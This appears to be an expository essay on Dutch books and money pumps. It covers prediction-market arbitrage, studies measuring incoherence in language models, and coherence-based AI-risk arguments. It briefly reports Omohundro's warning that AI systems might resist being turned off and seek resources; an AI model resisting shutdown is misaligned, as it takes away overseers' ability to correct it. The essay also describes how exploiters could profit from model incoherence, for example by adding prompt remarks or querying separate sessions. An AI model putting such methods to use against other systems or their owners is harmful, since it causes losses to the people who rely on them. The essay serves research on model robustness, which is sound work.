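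The 0.24% may mean that traders missed the exploits that were hard to find, but those exploits also offered little profit. In the confirmed pairs, opportunities tended to appear when few tickets were available, and the largest possible profit from each opportunity averaged around 100 dollars. One pair offered 6,630 opportunities, but the median among pairs with any was eight.

The break-even condition suggests that the cost of searching was not the main obstacle. The profit of 95,157 dollars comes to about 2 dollars for each of the 46,360 pairs. A language model can compare two short lists of claims for much less than that, and a person could read the 374 flagged pairs in a few days. An exploiter who captured all of the profit would therefore have easily covered the cost of the search, but one who captured a small part of it, or who searched less popular markets, might not have.

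The 0.24% is probably also too low. The researchers looked only at pairs, so they would have missed any exploit that needs claims from three markets. Reducing each market to five claims hid some relationships, and the language model gave no usable answer for a tenth of the pairs. Traders had exploited five of the 13 pairs, but the paper lists amounts for only four.

Saguillo and colleagues also defined a match strictly, leaving what they class as weaker dependencies for later work. One such dependency is that a team must win its semifinal to win the final. If a ticket on "wins the final" ever costs more than one on "wins the semifinal", a trader can sell the first, buy the second and be sure of a profit.

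#### How much of it was deliberate

The larger figures in the table may be too high. Saguillo and colleagues treat all of an account's trades within about an hour as part of one strategy. Someone who bought "yes" at 40 cents, changed their mind and bought "no" at 50 cents half an hour later would have locked in a profit of 10 cents, but the two prices may never have been available together. The researchers also let traders skip very unlikely outcomes when adding up the prices in a market, which leaves a small risk of losing everything.

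Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used a stricter method and estimated a much smaller total profit of 1.12 million dollars. They examined 259 million trades on Polymarket events that had several possible outcomes and were listed up to the end of 2025. For most of the total, they counted only complete sets of tickets that a trader had assembled within about ten seconds. The two studies cover different periods and strategies, so their estimates of 29 million and about 1 million dollars are not directly comparable, but the gap shows how much the estimated profit depends on what counts as an exploit.

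### Money that has to wait

A trader who buys a complete set of tickets on Polymarket may have to wait months for the event to settle. A guaranteed profit of 2% after six months is only about 4% a year, which a safe deposit might also pay. The forgone interest is a trading cost, so a Dutch book that takes longer to settle needs a larger margin to be worthwhile.

Polymarket lets traders avoid the wait in one direction. If exactly one of A, B and C will happen, a "no" ticket on A and a "no" ticket on B together pay the same as one dollar plus a "yes" ticket on C:

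| Outcome | "No" on A and "no" on B | One dollar and "yes" on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

The platform will immediately exchange the two "no" tickets for the dollar and the "yes" ticket, but it doesn't offer the reverse exchange. Gebele and colleagues found that 97% of the estimated profit came from strategies that used this conversion. Traders who had to wait for settlement made only about $32,000.

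In order-book data from April and May 2026, prices were also out of line less often in the direction that the conversion supports, and limited evidence on timing suggests that traders corrected them faster there. This fits the explanation that exploiters prefer trades that return their money quickly, although the two directions may differ in other ways. Gebele and colleagues built a prototype of the missing conversion, which would let traders collect profits in the other direction before settlement too.

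Waiting is a bigger problem when the two halves of a Dutch book are on different platforms. A "yes" ticket on one platform and a "no" ticket on another can together cost less than a dollar, but the trader can't cancel one against the other, so must hold both until the markets settle. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compares more than 100,000 events on ten platforms between 2018 and 2025. About 6% were listed on more than one platform at the same time. The prices of equivalent claims differed by 2% to 4% on average after trading costs, and these gaps persisted even in busy markets.

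Here, too, the exploiter needs to know that the claims are really the same. Kalshi, an American prediction market, and Polymarket have both offered bets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two often record different temperatures. A trader who bought "yes" on one and "no" on the other could lose both bets. When claims are in ordinary language, a trader may have to read the small print to prove that a set of bets can't lose.

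Language models should make this kind of reading cheaper. Saguillo and colleagues used a fairly small model from early 2025, which performed poorly on long lists of claims. Automated traders are also becoming more common. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tests AI models as traders on real prediction markets, and its agents can search all of Polymarket by keyword, category, trading volume and closing time. Those tools help an agent find individual markets. To find a Dutch book, it would still have to work out which markets are logically related, but it could do much of that by reading their rules. If the cost per query keeps falling, small stakes and slow settlement will do more than the difficulty of the search to keep incoherent prices from being exploited.

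### People who stop after a few rounds

Traders can exploit a market repeatedly because new people keep arriving with new prices, but a single person may learn from being exploited. Psychologists have studied this with preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. In a typical pair, one gamble offers a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large one, and many people choose the first but price the second higher.

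Suppose Eva prefers the safer gamble but values it at 8 dollars and the long shot at 12. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 12 dollars, let her swap it for the safer gamble, and then buy that back for 8. Eva ends up with neither gamble and 4 dollars less than she started with.

The economists Chu and Chu reported in 1990 that subjects in experiments with money pumps of this kind stopped reversing their preferences after a few rounds. This keeps $R$ very low in the break-even condition. An exploiter who takes 4 dollars from Eva three times makes 12 dollars, which would not pay for much searching. The experimenters needed no search because they chose gambles known to cause reversals.

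Laboratory money pumps are unusually easy to notice, however, because the same gambles recur within minutes and each loss is obvious. Someone who loses a little money over several months of purchases from different shops doesn't get this feedback. Learning to avoid one cycle also doesn't make a person coherent elsewhere, so an exploiter can move on to different gambles if they are easy to find.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig asked in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016) whether violating the rules of coherence leaves people worse off. They found little evidence that it does, and question whether coherence should serve as a general standard of good judgement. The break-even condition offers one explanation. Most people would stop after a few losses and have limited money to lose, so mapping their preferences to find a cycle would rarely be worth the effort.

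Some evidence points the other way. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman gave a large sample of Dutch adults a series of choices under different budgets. People whose choices were more consistent with maximizing some utility function tended to live in wealthier households. This doesn't show that inconsistency made the others poorer, since consistent choosers may also be better at managing money. Even if inconsistency did make them poorer, that wouldn't show that anyone had exploited them, because people can lose money through their own bad decisions.

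### One search against many copies

An exploit that works on Eva may fail on the next person, who has different preferences, but copies of an AI model are much more alike. If thousands of companies use the same model to set prices or make purchases, an exploiter can search for a weakness once and try it on all of them. In the example where the search costs 100 dollars and the exploiter makes a profit of 1.83 dollars per copy, the exploiter breaks even with 55 copies.

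Stopping after a loss protects an AI model that runs as many copies less than it protects a person. What one copy learns from three bad rounds helps the others only if it is passed on to them. If the model keeps no memory between conversations, even the same copy may lose to the exploit again the next day. Exploiters can also share the method, as happened with the ring attack on KataGo.

The copies' answers may vary, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. If the prices vary by more than the margin, a Dutch book that works against one copy may fail against another. But the variation creates a simpler exploit. If one copy sells a ticket for 45 cents and another buys the same ticket for 55, the exploiter can trade with both and gain 10 cents, regardless of the copies' other prices. An owner who runs both copies bears the whole loss, but can prevent it by giving all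 the copies a single price list.

A developer can correct every copy at once, which limits how long an exploit can be reused. The exploiter therefore has to recover the cost of the search before someone notices, and using the exploit on many copies makes it more noticeable. KataGo's training against the ring attack, for example, forced its attackers to search again. The developer can also spread the cost of its own search over all the copies, so it may be worth looking for weaknesses that would be too expensive to find if there were only one agent.

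## What searches of language models have found

Short exploits of current language models are easy to find because a model will give a probability for almost any claim. An exploiter can therefore write questions about related claims, already knowing how their probabilities should be related. Traders looking for Dutch books on a prediction market have to find related claims among those that people already trade.

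### Fourteen questions and a linear program

The stock example with three bets comes from an experiment by Andrews and Sarkar. They tested 15 models on 100 cases, each a particular stock on a particular day. For each case, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 claims about the next day's return, each in a separate session so the model couldn't see its other answers. They then used a linear program to calculate the margin of the 14 answers. With several variations on this design, they collected 365,100 answers.

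Every model was incoherent on average. The mean margin ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even 0.002 is too large to come from rounding, since the models answered to four decimal places and rounding can produce a margin of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B had a margin of at least 0.01 in six of the 100 cases.

If each question cost 1 cent, the search would cost 14 cents per case. At the mean margins, and without trading costs, an exploiter would recover that cost by staking about 70 cents against Mistral Small 3.2 or about 68 dollars against GPT-OSS-120B. These profits are hypothetical. A business that let a model set its prices could add a spread by moving each price in its own favour. Moving each price by 0.2 cents per dollar would protect GPT-OSS-120B in an average case, but Mistral Small 3.2 would need about 20 cents per dollar on each side, which few customers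 would accept.

More coherent models tended to forecast more accurately, but newer models were not always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B had a smaller mean margin than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released much later. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, which may explain some of the differences.

GPT-OSS-120B also answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five runs, so an exploit found against one copy would usually work against another copy given the same questions. For the same reason, averaging its answers over several runs reduced the margin only slightly.

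### Questions and remarks that increase incoherence

Andrews and Sarkar found larger margins when they asked about combinations of events. For two stocks on the same day, adding 16 questions about their joint returns raised GPT-OSS-120B's mean margin by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower the margin, because an exploiter can ignore them, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared question sets of the same size.

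Each of these sets had four questions about one stock's return and four about both stocks together. In some sets, the four joint claims were parts of a single claim, so that, for example, the probability that stock A falls sharply should equal the sum of four probabilities, one for each range in which stock B's return might land. In other sets, each joint claim involved a different range of stock A's return. The mean margin was about 0.001 higher in the first kind of set than in the second, and the difference was about 0.002 in a similar test with one stock over two days. Closer logical connections therefore increased the incoherence even when the number of questions stayed the same.

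Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, saying, for example, that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes raised the margin, by about a factor of ten in the worst cases. The most damaging notes expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

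Suppose a model prices a claim at 0.2 and its negation at 0.8, and the gut feeling in the note moves each price a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The prices become 0.25 and 0.79, which add up to 1.04 and have a margin of 0.02. An exploiter who can write part of the prompt may therefore be able to create incoherence instead of searching for it.

Andrews and Sarkar tested these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B and only with questions about stock returns. They chose that model partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in earlier trials.

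### One conversation or many

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single query, its incoherence almost disappeared. The remaining incoherence was about as large as rounding would produce.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar difference with questions about politics, economics, technology and society. They asked three models for probabilities and looked for Dutch books based on violations of three rules: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives should add up to 1, and a broad event should be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, the rate fell to 10%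 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no lasting set of opinions to apply them to. An exploiter should therefore ask each question in a new conversation, and a developer should show the model its earlier answers.

The developer's remedy works only if the model rereads the earlier answers that are logically related to its new one. That is easy with 14 claims about one stock, but a model with millions of users has given far too many answers to reread them all each time. The developer would need a way to find the related ones, which is much the same search that an exploiter has to do in a market.

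### The same claim in different words

In his unreviewed preprint, Dragonevskiy tested four small models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Before the first experiment, he wrote that he would abandon the project if the median margin was below 0.05 for every model. He recorded this condition in his own dated files rather than in an outside registry.

The models met the condition. Within a single question format, the largest median margin was 0.024. Dragonevskiy accepted this result for the test as planned, then looked more closely at the data. He compared each model's prices for the same claim in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English:

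| Model | Median margin within one format (planned test) | Mean margin between formats (later analysis) | Claims with a margin above 0.25 between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 8% |

A margin of 0.25 means the model's two prices for the same claim differ by 0.5. A further breakdown also included pairs of a claim and its negation. In this breakdown, the largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's ages, but for mountain heights and river lengths its median margin was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two bets. Dragonevskiy suggests that the model is incoherent about facts it hasn't learned well.

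This later analysis is weaker evidence than the planned test because he chose it after seeing the data. He discarded one run because a fault in reading the models' answers had turned "true" into "false". He also left a third question format out of the comparison because its answers hardly agreed with those in the other two.

Dragonevskiy attributes the difference between formats to how language models learn. Suppose half of the authors in the training data assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write 80% of the formal texts, and those who deny it write 80% of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will price the claim at 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. An exploiter can buy half a ticket at the lower price and sell half a ticket at the higher one, for a margin of 0.3.

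More data of the same kind would not help, because the model's predictions are already correct. The mistake is treating them as opinions about the claim, whose truth doesn't depend on how someone phrases the question. This result is about an idealized set of texts and doesn't prove that real models differ between formats for this reason.

### Repairing some rules and not others

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether correcting some kinds of incoherence also corrects others. They used ten rules, each relating two to four forecasts. One rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Another is that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, must equal the probability of both happening.

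The researchers started from ordinary forecasting questions, had a language model write related ones, and used another query to reject sets that lacked the intended structure, so they did not have to work out the logic of existing questions by hand. They put the resulting 500 sets of questions per rule to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Paleka and colleagues scored the answers by how much an exploiter could earn from an automated market maker that started at the model's prices and adjusted them with each trade. A set of answers failed if it was at least about as incoherent as pricing a claim at 0.5 and its negation at 0.6. For prices near 0 or 1, this measure is stricter than the margin. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum that is wrong by 0.1 and a margin of 0.05, the same as prices of 0.5 and 0.6, but the exploiter earns more than five times as much.

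Forecasters with better scores also tended to be more accurate. For some rules about conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. Paleka and colleagues therefore built a program that asked a model several related questions and used the exploiter's best trades to adjust the model's forecasts. The adjusted forecasts did better on the rules the program used but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate. An exploiter who can no longer profit from one rule may therefore still be able to profit from another.

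#### Training a model against an exploiter

Dragonevskiy built the correction into the model's training. He trained the smallest Qwen model to answer factual questions and penalized it for any profit an exploiter could make from two claims. The two claims were either a claim and its negation or the same claim in two formats. For comparison, he trained other copies on the facts alone. These are the average margins over four runs of each kind:

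| Claims in the Dutch book | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| One claim in two formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Three claims about an ordering (not trained) | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Two claims and their conjunction (not trained) | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

The penalty almost eliminated the incoherence between claims and their negations. Dragonevskiy had predicted that the improvement would not extend to rules about three claims, which belong to the next level of his hierarchy of traders. The results for conjunctions fit this prediction, since he judged the difference to be within the noise, but the results for orderings do not. In a typical ordering test, the three claims are that one mountain is higher than a second, that the second is higher than a third, and that the first is higher than the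 third. Training on facts alone made the model less coherent on these tests, and the penalty prevented most of that decline. In a later experiment with ten runs, the margin for orderings fell to 0.0015, below its level before training.

#### Coherent but uninformative

In two of the four runs with the penalty, the models became coherent but could no longer answer questions about orderings better than chance. Dragonevskiy found that such models had either priced every claim at 0.5 or given extreme prices that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Pricing every claim at 0.5 requires no knowledge, yet it prevents all Dutch books built from a claim and its negation.

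He then added a penalty for wrong prices on claims whose truth was known. With this change, eight of ten runs met his standard for stability. The models' factual accuracy was about 85%, slightly higher than with training on facts alone, and the median margin for negations was 0.0015. The penalty accounts for part of the improvement, because it more than halved the margin for negations when he used it without the exploiter. It did not reduce the differences between formats, so the improvement there came from training against the exploiter.

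The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, and most of the improvement carried over to a wording of "not" that wasn't used in training. The method was less reliable on the largest Qwen model, where one of four runs collapsed. Later runs with different settings did not collapse, but there were too few to show that the problem is solved.

Low margins can be misleading even without this training. Dragonevskiy reexamined his first experiment and found that the two larger Qwen models had been almost certain of nearly all their answers, although some questions were about invented people and objects. A model that assigns every claim a probability of 1 passes any test that compares two phrasings, a conjunction with its parts, or the steps of an ordering. Only tests that compare a claim with its negation detect the problem, with a margin of 0.5. A test of coherence therefore needs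 to include claims that cannot all be true, or it may reward a model for being confident in everything.

#### A trader that learns where to look

In the experiments described so far, the exploiter was given the information about which claims were related. Dragonevskiy also trained a small neural network to find the related claims without that information. The network received eight pairs of claims at a time, four of them genuine Dutch books and four decoys whose claims had no real logical connection. Its inputs included the prices and surface features such as shared words or the presence of a negation, but not which pairs were genuine. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine pairs, up from about 50% at the start. Training the language model against this network reduced the model's incoherence about as much as training it against an exploiter that was given the genuine pairs.

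Half of the pairs were genuine, which made the task much easier than searching a real market. If the network tripled the odds among Polymarket's election markets, only about one in 1,200 of the pairs it chose would be genuine. For the language model and matching program that screened those markets, the figure was about one in 29. Using a general-purpose model to read the claims is therefore likely to work better than relying on surface features, though someone still has to check the results.

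### Do language models choose in cycles?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models are bound to have preference cycles because they choose the words most likely to follow a prompt, not the action with the best consequences. Suppose a model's training has left it unsure which of four rankings to follow, and it always gives the more likely answer:

| Ranking, best to worst | Weight | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
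|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 20% | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 20% | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 20% | B | C | C |
| More likely answer | | A (60%) | B (60%) | C (60%) |

The model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Dan's preferences between laptops formed a cycle in the same way, with criteria instead of rankings.

A cycle can occur only if the model is unsure enough that no single ranking has more than half of the weight, because otherwise the more likely answer always agrees with the ranking that does. Goldstein leaves open how common such cycles are and accepts that a model may avoid them within one conversation, where it can see its earlier choices.

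Models usually sample their answers instead of always giving the most likely one, so an exploiter may not need a preference cycle. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, pays a small fee for each swap it accepts, and doesn't remember earlier offers. If the model owns A, the exploiter can keep offering B until the model accepts, which takes about ten offers on average. The exploiter can then offer A back, which the model accepts after just over one offer on average. The model then has A again but has paid two fees.

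#### Evidence for more than one ranking

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task. In one dilemma, a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

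Chawla and colleagues tested whether such results could be random errors by asking about every pair repeatedly. They checked the answers against a rule that any single ranking with simple random noise must obey. For example, if a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every task, the models broke this rule by more than chance would explain. They still broke it when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

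Breaking this rule doesn't always produce a cycle. A model that chose A over C 60% of the time would break it while still ranking A first and C last. The results are therefore good evidence against a single noisy ranking, but they don't measure how often an exploiter would find a money pump. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did, as Goldstein's argument would suggest. For Gemma 4 31B, though, one ranking was enough in every task except the jokes.

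#### Few cycles in simple investment choices

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments and found that cycles were rare. Each investment had an expected return and a measure of risk, and the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers tested sets of three investments in which a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, or the reverse. The model passed if its choice between the first and the third agreed with those preferences. Claude 4.5 Haiku passed 85.7% of these tests. The other models all passed at least 95.7%, and four of them passed every one.

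The two studies' findings are compatible. Investments described by only two numbers can be ranked by a simple rule, such as the return minus a penalty for risk, and a model that roughly follows such a rule will rarely make choices that form a cycle. There is no such rule for ranking jokes or moral dilemmas. The studies also used different measures, since Buchanan and Foster looked only at which option the model favoured, not at how strongly it favoured it.

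A perfect score doesn't rule out a large number of cycles either. The test covered at most 180 sets of three investments for each open-weight model. Even if these were a random sample, passing all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.7%. The 170 possible investments form 804,440 sets of three, so more than 13,000 of them could be cyclic.

Buchanan and Foster also asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, because the order can influence a model's choice. An exploiter would use whichever order was more profitable. When the two investments were identical, most of the models strongly favoured one of the two labels. Buchanan and Foster say this has no economic consequence, because the model gets the same investment either way. But if the bias were strong enough to outweigh a small fee, an exploiter could repeatedly sell a model the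 investment it already owned.

Searching for cycles of three options was enough in both studies, because the models had to choose one option from every pair, and any set of such choices that contains a longer cycle also contains a cycle of three. Some cycles of three may still be rare enough that finding them takes a long search.

### The long exploits that remain untested

Some incoherent beliefs can be exploited only by combining many more bets, and these experiments could hardly have found such cases. Any incoherence in the 14 stock prices can be exploited with at most four bets, Paleka and colleagues used rules with at most four questions, and Dragonevskiy went no further than three claims.

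The largest sets of questions that Andrews and Sarkar used covered four days of returns, with 256 possible outcomes. Their linear program considered all the questions in a set together, so a Dutch book with any number of bets would have added to the margin. But the margin doesn't show how many bets an exploit needs. If three of a model's prices already allow a profitable Dutch book, a positive margin is no evidence that a longer one also exists.

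To test for long exploits, researchers would first have to remove the short ones. They could ask a model about thousands of connected claims, adjust its answers until every set of three or four was coherent, and then search the whole collection with a good solver. Dragonevskiy's training comes closest, since he reduced incoherence within pairs and then looked at triples.

A long exploit with a large margin needs a model that is confident about many interlocking claims, perhaps because it learned them from different sources. Thousands of statements about which historical figures met, and when, might work. Random parity equations would be unsuitable because a sensible model would assign each one a probability of about 0.5.

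The solver might find a probability distribution that agrees with all the adjusted prices, which would prove that no Dutch book remained among those claims. It might find a Dutch book that nobody could have found by checking small sets. Or it might run out of time, and then neither the researchers nor an exploiter with the same tools would know whether a Dutch book remained.

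## What this does to coherence-based arguments about AI risk

One of the older arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous starts from the claim that incoherent systems can be exploited. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving system will remove its own "irrationalities and vulnerabilities" and become a rational economic agent, whatever its original design. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) expected such systems to seek efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) warned that without special precautions even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to break into other machines.

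A rational agent in this sense maximizes expected utility. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. An agent can be coherent without doing this.

### The argument and the step that depends on search

The philosopher Adam Bales gives the most careful statement of the argument. Adapted from Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, it runs:

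1. If an agent doesn't maximize expected utility, some series of bets or trades would lead it into a sure loss.
2. An agent that is open to such losses is less competent than it could be.
3. Developers, competition and AI systems themselves will make advanced AI very competent.
4. Advanced AI systems will therefore act as if they maximize expected utility.

Omohundro's warning adds a further step, from maximizing expected utility to dangerous behaviour.

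The difficulty of finding exploits matters most to the claim about competence, because an exploit does no harm until someone uses it or the agent runs into it. Katja Grace allows for this in her summary of the argument for the research group AI Impacts, where she says the losses occur "at least in some situations, though they may not arise".

### What money pumps can establish

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the argument's starting point. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose an option that is worse by their own standards than another available one. The most cited theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility, and it doesn't involve losses. Dutch book theorems do involve losses,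 but they constrain only beliefs.

Some commenters objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. He replied that the claim about losses is false whatever the theorems are called. Connecting the axioms to losses requires a money pump for each axiom, and a money pump relies on assumptions about how the agent will behave.

For one of the axioms, called independence, the money pump is simple. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a 90% chance of five million, but also prefer a 9% chance of five million to a 10% chance of one million. These preferences contain no cycle, but no expected-utility maximizer could have them. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2015, describes how to charge such a person for nothing:

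- The person holds the 10% chance of one million and pays a cent to switch to the 9% chance of five million.
- The exploiter rolls the first of two ten-sided dice. Nine times out of ten, this settles that neither gamble wins.
- Otherwise, the choice is now between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million, so the person pays another cent to switch back.

The person ends up one or two cents poorer than if they had never switched.

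The axiom of continuity has no such argument behind it. It requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you would trade B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A were high enough. Bales describes an agent that violates continuity by paying a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or any smaller amount. That may be strange, but the penny always buys a lower risk of C, so the agent is not guaranteed to end up worse off.

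The main dispute is over completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose Frank can't rank a job in Lisbon against one in Oslo, and still can't if the Lisbon salary is slightly lower. He might give up the Lisbon job for the Oslo job, then switch back at the lower salary and end up worse off, with the same job at lower pay.

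Thornley points out that Frank can avoid this by never choosing anything he likes less than an option he has already turned down. A commenter who refers to "my argument in the book", presumably Gustafsson, replies that nothing justifies this policy at the second choice, because the better Lisbon job is gone by then and Frank doesn't prefer the Oslo job to what remains. This may be right about what rationality requires. But for predicting how AI systems will behave, it is enough that a simple policy prevents the loss, since training could produce an agent that follows it. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness does succeed when the aim is to model a system's behaviour.

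The same policy also protects an agent with circular preferences. In Ben's cycle, he pays to swap A for C, which he likes better, and the exploiter then offers him B. He prefers B to C, but he has already given up A, which he prefers to B, so under the policy he refuses. He has paid one fee, for something he wanted. Every money pump ends by giving the agent back what it started with, minus some money, so the policy blocks all of them even if no one has found the cycle.

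Ben's preferences are still circular, and he sometimes has to act against one of them. He also has to remember what he has given up, which a language model that starts each conversation afresh can't do. But if he has that memory and can always decline a trade, he is safe from money pumps despite being incoherent, so avoiding exploitation doesn't require coherent preferences.

No rule of this kind for beliefs takes as little computation. To refuse the bet that completes a Dutch book, an agent has to notice that accepting it would guarantee an overall loss. Checking this can be as hard for the agent as finding the Dutch book is for the exploiter. The agent can still protect itself by refusing to bet or by quoting wide spreads between its buying and selling prices.

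### Why a capable system might stay exploitable

Even if violating any of the axioms exposed an agent to a money pump, a capable system might not remove all its incoherence. Bales gives the example of company boards, which often decide by majority vote even though their companies face harsh competition. Even if each director ranks the options consistently, the board's preferences can form a cycle, much as Dan's did when he combined his criteria for laptops. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because the cycles rarely cost them much or because voting has other advantages.

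Bales argues that the benefits of being immune to exploits are smaller than they seem. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Someone who can't find a money pump can use fraud or threats instead, which also work on perfectly coherent agents.

Removing preference cycles to become immune to exploitation also takes effort that a system could instead put into something else, such as understanding the stock market. Full expected-utility maximization may take an impractical amount of computation, although a system could approximate it or use a coarser description of the world.

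An AI system with circular preferences may also have a less obvious reason to keep the cycle when it designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor's preferences consistent, it has to drop one of the three, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would regard as paying to make things worse.

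Filling gaps in an agent's preferences carelessly can make matters worse. A commenter on Thornley's post suggests that filling some gaps might take 100 times as much thought, while filling them arbitrarily could create cycles. For example, an agent that tossed a coin for every comparison would have cyclic preferences over about a quarter of all sets of three options.

In a footnote, Bales considers the strongest argument for removing every fault. Accidental losses give a system reason to fix only the faults it is likely to run into, but an adversary could target any fault. This argument is weaker when faults are hard to find, because an adversary can target only the faults it can find. Finding a Dutch book hidden among thousands of claims may require more computation than anyone has.

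The argument therefore doesn't show that AI systems will be coherent in every situation. Bales defends the weaker conclusion that pressure from exploitation moves them closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

### How hard the pressure pushes on a rare fault

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways that pressure toward coherence could work. An agent may change its own preferences when it notices that they waste money. Its makers may correct it or select a better version, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors.

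In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for less than the 5-dollar membership offered. Any gym might make these offers without studying the assistant, and the user can see the result on the bill, so there is a strong incentive to correct the fault.

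A rare fault can cost less than the search for it. The agent with one reversed pair among 1,000 options has about a one in 1.5 million chance of ever going round its cycle. If doing so costs about 3 dollars in fees, the average loss per copy is 0.0002 cents. Finding the fault could take 499,500 comparisons, which would cost about 50 dollars at a hundredth of a cent each. The search would therefore pay for itself only if the developer ran around 25 million copies.

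If the reversed pair includes the agent's favourite option, the agent goes round the cycle about once every 2,000 offers. A single copy would then lose as much as the search cost after about 34,000 offers. In both cases the incoherence is a single wrong comparison, but the pressure to remove it is very different.

Selection by developers has a similar weakness. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a system by their average scores on separate sets of tasks. The versions are identical except that one has a fault that occasionally costs it a point. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 1, the difference in averages is twice its standard error after $8/f^2$ tasks per version, where $f$ is the fraction of tasks on which the fault appears:

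| How often the fault appears | Tasks per version to detect it from averages | Average number of tasks before it appears once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 10 | 800 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8 trillion | 1 million |

Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the noise. AI training is also more complicated than comparing two averages. The last column shows that a developer who can recognize the fault when it happens needs far fewer tasks. But hidden incoherence is often hard to recognize because each choice or price looks sensible by itself.

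Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. She notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although AI systems may be easier to change. Her argument is convincing for faults that cause regular, visible losses, including faults, such as reward loops, that do so without an exploiter. It gives little reason to expect a system to lose a fault that almost never harms it.

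### Coherence as far as an observer can tell

Yudkowsky's own position is weaker than the four-step argument. His *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. It adds that if a powerful AI goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, humans "won't see that either with our tiny human brains", so it may make sense for humans to treat the system as coherent.

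Yudkowsky's Arbital article predicts that people won't be able to specify in advance any large violation of coherence by a sufficiently optimized agent. If people can work out with little computation where the violation will occur, the agent can too. And if the violation is large enough for people to care about, it should do enough damage to be worth removing.

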